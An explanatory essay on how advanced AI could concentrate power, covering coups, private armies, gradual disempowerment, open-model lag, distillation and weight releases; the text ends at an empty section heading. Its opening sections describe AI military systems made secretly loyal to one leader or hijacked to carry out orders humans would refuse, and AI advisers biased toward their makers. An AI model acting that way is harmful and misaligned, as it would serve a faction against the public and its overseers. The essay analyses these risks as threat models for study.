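A coup by a head of state or a general would begin with ordinary rearmament. The government buys autonomous systems to replace some of its soldiers, perhaps in a hurry because war seems close. The designers make the systems give too much weight to one person's orders, and nobody corrects this because that person is formally the commander-in-chief. He later gives an order that human troops might well have refused. The machines carry it out, and the remaining human forces either cannot respond in time or decide that resistance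 is hopeless.

Someone could gain control of an army's AI systems in two ways even if the official chain of command has no flaws. The systems could be secretly loyal to that person, or a group with much better cyber capabilities than the defenders could take them over. Forethought notes that a single dominant supplier would make both easier, because many of the army's systems would share the same weaknesses.

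A coup carried out with AI would differ from past coups most in its aftermath. Dictators have always had to keep their generals, police chiefs and backers satisfied. A ruler with enough capable AI could replace these allies, and a general strike would not trouble him if machines did the work. That might make his rule very hard to end. Anyone tempted to help him would also have reason to worry, because he could later replace them.

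### Building a private force

A company that wanted its own army today would have to hire thousands of people and buy large amounts of equipment over many years, and the authorities would stop it long before it became dangerous. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company could build one with very few people. The company automates its own research and pulls ahead of its competitors. It then automates other work, earns enormous sums, and builds factories and general-purpose robots that have legitimate uses. When the government moves to break up the company as a monopoly, its chief executive uses this industrial capacity to make weapons, and no employee exposes the plan because hardly any are left.

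Cotra writes that the company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Or it could sell that AI to the police and the army until they could not function without it. If the systems had been trained to put the company first, she writes, the government would be like a state run by foreign double agents.

Building a hidden arsenal requires more than the other routes. Years of invention would have to happen in months, robots would have to be good enough to run factories, and the government would have to let a company acquire a vast industrial base without looking closely at it. Factories also take up land and use electricity that somebody else supplies, so an arms industry is harder to keep secret than software. A company seems more likely to gain control by making the state dependent on it, since the state would pay for this willingly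 and each contract could look sensible.

A head of state could also build a private force, and more easily, because he could disguise it as ordinary military procurement.

### Removing the checks from inside

An elected leader could use AI to remove a check on his power, even without any robots. After winning office legitimately, he could cite national security to bring the most capable AI under an agency that answers to him, then replace civil servants with AI systems. This may well improve services and save money, so he would appear to be modernising the state. But civil servants also question orders, carry them out slowly or tell the press. If the AI systems never do these things, that check is gone. The loss matters most in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

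Cheap AI labour would also let an unscrupulous leader use powers that the law already gives him. Most governments have too few inspectors, auditors and prosecutors to fully enforce their rules. With unlimited staff, he could investigate every opponent for every minor offence and leave his friends alone. Forethought adds that he would benefit from a vast staff of political strategists, propagandists and lawyers looking for loopholes. If a crisis then gave him emergency powers, too little resistance might remain to stop him from sidelining the legislature.

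Opponents would presumably have AI too, and a free press and independent courts could expose much of this early. But the judge who ruled for Anthropic was reviewing a sweeping public order. A court would have much weaker grounds to rule against a leader who took many small steps, each arguably lawful. This way of seizing a state also needs less new technology than the others, which is a good reason to take it more seriously.

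A leader who successfully took over a country would still be far from controlling the future. 80,000 Hours stresses that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. A coup in a country far ahead in AI would come closest to giving one person that control, because the new ruler could inherit a decisive advantage over every other country's army.

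### States that no longer need their citizens

The public could also lose power without anyone seizing it. A government that depends on its people's work has selfish reasons to look after them. Healthy and educated citizens earn more and pay more tax, and discontented ones can strike or rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies came to supply most of the state's revenue, these reasons would disappear, and the government might mostly serve the companies instead.

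Some researchers call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many oil states. Rulers who can sell oil do not need to tax their people, so they have less need to bargain with them and are often less accountable. AI could have the same effect in countries without oil. The EuroSafeAI post says that labour receives about 55% of GDP and predicts that this share will fall as AI takes over work. The income workers lost would go to owners of capital, who are far fewer, even if competition kept AI companies' profits low.

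Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalise the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well only because they needed human participation. This could change without anyone intending harm. Companies and government departments replace people with cheaper and better machines, and those that hold back lose out to those that don't. Companies that profit from automation then use their money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more of it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity as a whole, including company executives, could lose its influence. Their argument therefore gives more support to the claim that most people would lose power than to the claim that a few would gain it.

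Norway doesn't fit the intelligence curse well, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners don't fit it well either. Most of them don't work, yet governments treat them with great care because they vote. These cases suggest that institutions can keep a state attentive to people whose labour it doesn't need, if those institutions were strong before the money arrived.

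The reply is that neither case is extreme enough. Norwegians kept their jobs and went on paying taxes, and pensioners live among working relatives who would object if the state abandoned them. No state has ever governed a population whose work was almost entirely worthless to it. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that modern democracy is a recent exception that arose under unusual conditions, which may not last. On this evidence, the curse looks like a real pressure on governments, strongest where institutions are already weak, but not an inevitable outcome.

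Elections might even continue as usual. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who wrote its profile of the problem and co-wrote the coup report, imagines a rich America where voters have few material complaints and choose whichever candidate promises the most generous handouts. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters could in theory remove the oligarchs, but hardly anyone tries to.

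One actor could also become too rich for anyone else to rival. If a company or country had a monopoly on the best AI and grew faster than the rest of the world for long enough, it would, by simple arithmetic, end up with more than 99% of all resources. The profile adds that many complications make this less likely, starting with the need for the monopoly to last. It also describes an even more speculative scenario in which the leader in AI reaches outer space first and claims the resources there.

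### People who cannot see what is happening

Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so they would have good reason to unite against it if they saw it coming. 80,000 Hours lists several things that could stop them from doing so. Companies and governments may keep their most capable systems secret. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that are biased towards the interests of the companies that built them, whether by design or because nobody checked. Someone with superior AI could also run a lobbying campaign tailored to each member of a legislature.

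In the profile's fictional scenario, a president wants to block a merger between two giant AI companies. Official economic models, which run on one company's systems, predict disaster if she does. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger get persuasive arguments for it, because the same two companies supply the assistants. The president's plan quietly fails, without anyone breaking a law or obviously lying.

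Hadshar considers this the least studied part of the problem and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration by itself. The evidence on persuasion is growing. According to the EuroSafeAI post, a UK government study found AI more persuasive in conversation than expert human persuaders. But persuading someone in a chat is much easier than changing a country's politics, where opponents, journalists and rival AI systems all offer counterarguments. Legislators lobbied by AI systems can also learn to give those messages less weight.

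The economic, informational and military routes could reinforce one another. Hadshar's main concern, as her interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises it, is that people with less economic power can resist less and confusion keeps them from noticing what is happening, which makes it easier to seize power. AI could also make power less concentrated. 80,000 Hours allows that cheap and capable models might narrow the differences between people, make governments more transparent, or help large groups work out what they want. There may also be a low limit to the abilities that matter most, which would keep anyone from getting far ahead.

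Some people might welcome a degree of concentration. A single developer, with no competitors to race against, could take more care over safety, and a world with one dominant power might avoid great-power war. According to the profile, these benefits deserve to be taken seriously, but there are other ways to get them, and the struggle to become the dominant power could itself be extremely dangerous. It also warns that remedies can backfire. For example, stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for the officials who oversee them.

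### How likely is it?

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared on LessWrong. The post estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

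Anyone who doubts that both conditions will be met would estimate a lower overall risk. Someone who gave them a 40% chance of both being met would put the risk from these scenarios at about 9%. Christiano thinks the second condition is far from assured. He estimates about a 50% chance that AI itself would take over if developers built it as fast and as easily as they could. AI takeover and human rule through AI partly exclude each other, since people can use AI to rule only if they can control it.

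Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company total about 8%. According to nonplus, this share is smaller mainly because a company must first overcome its own government, which can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

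The suspension of Fable 5 and the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic support the view that a state can constrain an AI company. The company has no police force, it depends on data centres on some state's territory, and its executives live under that state's laws. If the head of government works with the company, the state helps it instead of stopping it. That would explain why an alliance between the two ranks above a company acting alone.

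The obstacle holds only while the government can see what the company is doing and act in time. In Cotra's scenario, it can do neither, because the company's capabilities grow too quickly or the police and army already run on its models. A reader named Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation seemed much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what frontier models are trained to do. This would stop the company but create a different concentration of power, which Linch also found fairly concerning. Governments have so far acted quickly against AI companies when they wanted to. It would take a very sudden jump in capability to change that, so nonplus's ranking seems reasonable even to someone who doesn't accept the figures.

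The figures deserve little weight. nonplus says that the ranges are wide and that the estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Such a model can make a person's guesses consistent, but it cannot add evidence for them. Breakthrough Journal objects to seemingly precise probabilities of catastrophe in general and asks people to examine the pathways and the assumptions behind the mathematics. nonplus's post does set out its pathways separately, along with the questions that would most change the author's mind, so a critic can dispute the pathways without arguing about the total.

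The sources are closely connected. Hadshar contributed to both the coup report and the 80,000 Hours profile, von Knebel works at Forethought, and the estimates appeared in Forethought's newsletter. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. The sources' agreement shows that one small community has thought the argument through, but it is much weaker evidence of what political scientists, soldiers or constitutional lawyers would think of it.

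## Do the leading developers pull away, or do others catch up?

A company or country could use AI to dominate others only if its systems were far better than theirs and stayed better for long enough to exploit the lead. Through 2026, the best open-weight models were three to seven months behind the best closed ones by most published measures. That gap is short by the standards of most industries, but there is much less evidence on whether it would stay short once AI did a large share of AI research.

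### Measuring the lag

Open-weight models are a convenient stand-in for everyone outside the leading companies, because anyone can test them and their developers mostly have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI compares them with closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. This lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

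The phrase "not significantly better" sets a low bar for open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled test scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Mozilla compared open-weight and closed models using data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. On Mozilla's trend lines, open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But the time horizon of open-weight models doubled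 every 3.9 months, and if both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year. That would be surprising, and the fit may be based on too few models. Mozilla describes its method only as a simplified reproduction.

The third estimate concerns only cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tests of particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February.

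The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. But running a company or a military campaign looks more like the long attack than the short tasks, so a lag measured on short tasks may understate the gap that matters for power.

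### What the measurements miss

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that these models were about seven months behind on one of Epoch AI's own less familiar tests, which involves reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

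Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so its comparison may also leave out the leaders' best unreleased models, such as Claude Mythos Preview in April. Tuning and secrecy both make the published lag shorter than the real one.

These measures also give only the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model has matched. They cannot show how long it will take to match today's leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. AISI likewise warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

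The next open-weight models did not quickly catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose arrival set off talk of restrictions in Washington, did better than GLM-5.2 when AISI and its American counterpart tested it together. But The Decoder reported that it was far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, led by a newer Z.ai model, were 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. That is a longer lag than AISI found, but the two use different tests, so it does not prove that the gap has widened, though it also does not suggest that the gap is about to close.

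### Catching up with a tenth of the computing power

The followers are closer to the leaders than their resources would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used roughly a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

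General technical progress explains only a little of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress using an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Over six months, that reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.7, far short of ten. The rest must come from copying, unusually good research, or tuning that makes the models look closer than they are.

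A capability is easier to copy once someone has shown that it is possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. Researchers who change jobs also take what they know with them, including which experiments failed.

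However, published methods and staff moves do not favour followers much. Leaders also read what followers publish, and they can hire the people who wrote it. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to make progress. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

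### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a follower has a better model to learn from. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce the good ones. In the strict technical sense, distillation means training the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, but a large amount of text is enough to transfer useful skills.

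DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights that was distilled from R1, meaning trained on its output, scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Such training needs only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, of R1's output. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broadly similar performance several times, though probably not tenfold. The savings can be greater for a narrow skill. Distilled models also tend to do better on tests than in general use, and their developers still have to do large-scale training by trial and error to make them reason well in varied settings.

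Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, and cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that this much data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. In July Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, saying the practice could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them.

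Anthropic has an obvious interest in this claim, since it loses business to cheaper rivals, but Epoch AI's analysis makes it technically plausible because the method works and the alleged volume would be large enough to matter. This doesn't establish how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude. An investigator would need the companies' training records to find out, and Mozilla's review of notable open releases shows that developers rarely publish even a full description of their data.

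The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly on the browser attacks. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse to write attacks for ordinary customers, which would leave few examples for a model trained on their outputs. If so, distillation lets a follower copy only the capabilities that the leader makes available to customers.

That dependence matters for the concentration of power. When a company sells its best model to everyone, rivals can use the model's outputs to train their own. If the company wanted to use the model for its own advantage instead, it could keep the model for itself or for selected customers, and others would lose this way of catching up just when they most needed it.

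### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

The cost of training a model to classify photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why such savings do not necessarily let smaller developers catch up. In the paper's model, better hardware provides more computation per dollar, and better algorithms provide more performance per computation. A developer's performance is therefore f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money it invests, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance.

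As both conversions improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, including for the developers with the largest budgets (the performance effect). Suppose one developer spends $1 billion and another $100 million, and efficiency then improves tenfold. The smaller developer can now build what only the larger one could build before, but the larger one can build what would previously have cost $10 billion, so it still reaches new capabilities first.

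Smaller developers catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget gains almost nothing. Much office work may be similar, and a company that can already translate its contracts perfectly well has no reason to pay for a better translator. In direct competition, however, a small advantage can be worth a great deal. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples, and military conflict seems an even clearer one. Equal access to last year's capability could therefore greatly increase prosperity without changing the balance of power much.

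Pilz and colleagues also expect large developers to extend their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best methods secret. An early lead may bring customers and economies of scale that outlast the lead. Releasing weights works against these advantages because it spares others the cost of training.

### When the same lag becomes a larger lead

The same lag in months can mean a large or small advantage in capability, depending on how fast the leader is improving. If a leader's capability doubles every four months, a follower that stays four months behind will always have half the leader's capability.

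Now suppose AI speeds up the leader's research, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.6, and the third 3.24. The follower still reaches each level four months after the leader, but the leader fits more and more doublings into those four months.

| Doublings completed by the leader | Months taken at a steady pace | Months taken with acceleration | Leader's advantage at a steady pace | Leader's advantage with acceleration |
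|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 2 times | About 3 times |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 2 times | About 5 times |
| 15 | 60 | 32 | 2 times | About 13 times |

These numbers illustrate how an unchanged lag can turn into a much larger lead. They are not estimates, and they depend on two assumptions that may well be wrong.

The first assumption is that the doublings keep getting faster. At this rate, infinitely many of them would fit into 40 months, which is impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Developers have to train a model, test it and run experiments with it before it can help build the next one, and some of these steps are hard to shorten. A real acceleration would therefore eventually slow down, though it might first go far enough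 to matter.

The second assumption is that the lag stays at four months. If faster research shortened the follower's lag in the same proportion as the leader's doubling time, the advantage would stay at two. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes a "slipstream effect" that could cause this. Frontier models would find more efficient algorithms, which would reduce the computing power others need to build capable models. But the followers would have to learn of those algorithms, and a leader that expected a decisive lead would have a strong reason to keep them secret.

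### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI already helps with AI research, so the dispute is about how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. Automating research would not guarantee this, because new ideas become harder to find as a field advances. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

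Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration is that three quantities multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, which compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research effort. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a model's capability improves when algorithms become more efficient. They use a value of 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's index. The third is how much each added point raises the productivity of research. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, productivity must rise by more than about 15% per point to meet the condition.

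Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised research productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At 15% a point, seven extra points would nearly triple research productivity, which is roughly what it takes to triple efficiency again. At 9%, the same seven points would not quite double it, so progress would slow unless developers kept adding people and chips. This counts against a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026, but the gap between 9% and 15% is not wide for such a rough calculation, and they think the figure has been rising.

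The 9% depends on what engineers and their employers report about their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR claimed gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave roughly 4 times. Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. All these figures show rapidly growing use, but coding is only one part of research, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase may have started from a very small base.

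OpenAI's figure may even weaken the case for acceleration. If running coding agents already takes up much of the company's research spending, its research effort has grown faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assume. The return to that effort would then be lower, and the 15% threshold would be too low.

In tests reported in recent system cards, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they seldom succeed at complex debugging. This uneven ability could produce a temporary spurt in research. If training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need a thousand times less, the total falls by only about half, because the other process needs as much as before. Shortages of data, chips for experiments or human judgement could hold research back in the same way.

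An acceleration could also be narrow. Models might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without getting much better at diplomacy or running a factory. The company that owned them would have a large lead in AI research, but not necessarily in the abilities that give someone power over a society.

Two researchers who worked on the paper, writing for METR (2026), say they know least about the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI, but their rivals would also want this information.

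*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which research gains compound from one generation of AI to the next only if feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. A more productive research operation can move faster without its gains compounding, so rapid progress alone does not prove that feedback is strong.

A leader could pull away well before reaching that threshold if AI sped up its research more than its rivals'. Epoch AI expects this to become important in the next few years, because companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models as researchers. The 9% estimate is therefore more reassuring about an explosion in capability than about the gap between companies.

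### Could a lead become decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all its rivals combined. Commercial leadership falls far short of this, and even a thirteenfold advantage in some measure of capability might not be enough. To gain a decisive advantage, a leader would have to turn better software into the power to defeat other states, or make their resistance pointless, before they caught up or united against it.

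Physical limits make that conversion slow. An AI system may design a better weapon in an afternoon, but people or robots must still mine the materials, build the factory and test the result. Chips and power stations also take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of electricity and capital, or slow economic growth, could limit the computing power that progress has depended on. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factory. However, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so even if a model had completed every attack there, that would not have shown it could disable a country.

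A monopoly on a powerful technology can end before its holder turns it into lasting control, as the early history of nuclear weapons shows. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Four years is much longer than any AI company's present lead, yet the United States did not gain control over the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and using them would have been monstrous as well as risky. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might help to design its successor.

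Rivals today also have more means of resistance than the Soviet Union had in 1945. A state with nuclear missiles on submarines can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing most of its other forces. To dominate such a state, the leader in AI would have to find the submarines, stop the missiles or prevent the order to fire, and be confident of succeeding the first time. Very advanced AI might make this possible, but nobody has shown how. A company that tried it would first have to overcome its own government.

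Anthropic nevertheless says its primary concern is an authoritarian government using superior AI to gain permanent military superiority. It points out that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Published estimates of the lag between developers would then not show how close that government was.

Rival states may act before it is clear whether a lead will become decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state bidding for dominance through AI should expect others to sabotage it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with spying, move to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every government knew this, none would have much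 to gain from racing for sole control.

The threat is somewhat credible because frontier AI needs so much equipment. Kembery describes the usual assumption that capable models come from huge data centres, which are hard to hide and therefore easy to target. He expects smaller and more efficient models to weaken that assumption. Destroying a data centre also leaves intact any copies of the weights stored elsewhere, so sabotage may delay a leader without removing what it has learned.

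Timing is a more serious problem. Rivals can count buildings from a satellite, but an acceleration in research would happen in software, inside a company that has good reason to hide it. In the worked example, the leader's last five doublings take less than six months. A government that needed that long to notice the acceleration, agree on what it meant and prepare an attack would be too late. If it attacked earlier, on weaker evidence, it might start a war over a lead that would never have become decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make their intentions and limits clear to one another. This would reduce the risk of miscalculation, but rivals still could not see what was happening inside a model.

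The threat of sabotage also restrains a government only if it expects other states to carry it out. That threat might stop one government from dominating the world, but foreign rivals have much less reason to bomb a data centre that a president is using against his own citizens.

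## What does a release of model weights hand over, and what does it leave behind?

A developer that publishes a model's weights spares everyone else the work of catching up with that model. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The company's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranked the model behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. K3 is a useful case because it is close to the frontier but too large for most people to run.

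### What the recipient gains

Once someone has downloaded a copy of K3, Moonshot cannot take it back, so they can use it for as long as they have machines to run it on. The copy will become outdated, though, unless they update it with information about events after its training.

Anyone able to run a released model can also keep their work private. A hospital that runs K3 on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to an AI company. The Pentagon has similar privacy with its copy of Claude, but few customers have the bargaining power to get such an arrangement.

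Recipients can also change the model. According to the agency Digital Applied's blog post *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot release. Cursor disclosed in March that the original training accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind its product, and its own training for the rest. Starting from Moonshot's weights saved Cursor a lot, but modifying the model so thoroughly was still a large project.

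Researchers can run any test they like on downloaded weights and study what happens inside the model as it works. The developer of a closed model can refuse them access or quietly give them weaker answers, as Anthropic first planned to do with Fable 5. Seger and colleagues describe outside scrutiny as a common reason for opening up development, but note that the argument assumes more reviewers will find more flaws. Weights are much harder to read than ordinary program code. A researcher might find that a model avoids a certain subject but be unable to tell whether anyone intended this, because the best evidence would be in the training data.

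Finally, a customer who cannot run K3 can choose who runs it for them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. But the licence still gives Moonshot a say in which large companies may host the model. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue and its affiliates' together exceed $20 million over twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it.

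### What stays with others

The weights are the result of training and contain no instructions for repeating it. Nvidia (2026), which offers K3 on a trial service, lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as "Undisclosed". Moonshot did publish some of its engineering work. A set of third-party notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, counts six software repositories under permissive licences, including the platform used to train the model to act as an agent, and cites a 47-page technical report. Another developer could learn a lot from these but could not rebuild K3 without the data.

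None of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla checked came with enough information about its data to count as open source. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) list the division of systems into open and closed among the difficulties of applying a software concept to AI. K3, for example, has permissively licensed tools, more restricted weights and secret data. But fuller disclosure is possible. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

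The recipient also needs skilled staff, either its own or someone else's. K3's design breaks most of the assumptions behind existing software for running models, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). LMSYS worked with engineers from Moonshot and Nvidia to have tools for running and further training the model ready on the day of release. Even so, a user who tried two software packages on slightly older chips reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that one failed because of a memory fault and the other needed two fixes before it worked.

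That experience fits the results of a developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData. Of 1,411 respondents, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing power as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance, and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

Closed developers also keep their customers and their integrations with other companies' software. Mozilla acknowledges that these developers supply common security and health-privacy certifications as standard. A cautious buyer may therefore pay for a closed service even if a free model could do the same work.

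The developer also decides whether to release the next model, and on what terms. Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights. Willison (2026) reported that it launched the next version, K3.1 Pro, as a paid service and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot's licence terms have also become stricter since July 2025, when the K2 licence added only a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. People who have built on K3 can keep it whatever Moonshot decides, but they cannot make the company release its successor.

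### Does openness disturb the concentration of power?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that these remaining dependencies matter more than the release. Their influential *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, credits openness with three benefits: transparency, which lets outsiders examine a system; reusability, which lets them use it; and extensibility, which lets them build on it without paying for the original training. The paper then examines the resources that large AI systems depend on.

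The largest companies have data that others lack, and even public data is expensive to clean and organise. People also have to label examples and rate a model's answers, often for low pay, and publishing the finished model does not give competitors that labour. The frameworks for writing and training models are mostly open already, but the two best known, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. Outsiders who use them produce work that fits easily into those companies' systems, and learn skills that the companies can look for when hiring. Computing power is the most expensive resource, and many developers also depend on Nvidia's proprietary software for its chips.

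Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. It allows some oversight and experimentation, but mostly on top of systems that only a few companies can afford to build. They also argue that companies use the language of openness to strengthen their position, for example when asking for lighter regulation. The 2023 preprint, *Open (For Business)*, had already found that "open" was often more a marketing term than a technical description.

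The argument about frameworks is the weakest part of this. OpenAI adopted PyTorch, a free tool from its competitor Meta, without coming under Meta's control, and Meta handed the project to an independent foundation in 2022. Computing power is different because each user needs their own share and cannot copy someone else's.

Advocates of open models mostly accept that these resources are concentrated, but they think owning a model is still valuable. In his introduction to Mozilla's report, Raffi Krikorian describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants using a model that runs on their phones without a signal. He writes that the farmers own this tool and could not have rented it. He also compares AI with the early web, when an open community stopped one company from controlling the browser.

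The browser comparison supports both sides. Mozilla's open-source Firefox helped end Microsoft's dominance of the web, and it ran on computers people already had. But open code did not prevent Google from becoming dominant. Most people now use its Chrome browser, whose code is largely open source and which Google could promote through its search engine.

The word "alone" is important in Widder and colleagues' conclusion. An advocate of open release can accept that free weights would not break up the cloud industry and still argue that, without downloadable models, a customer refused by the few leading developers would have nowhere else to go. Open release reduces the developers' power over that customer, but it has much less effect on the power of whoever owns the chips.

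### The same weights on one server and on ten thousand

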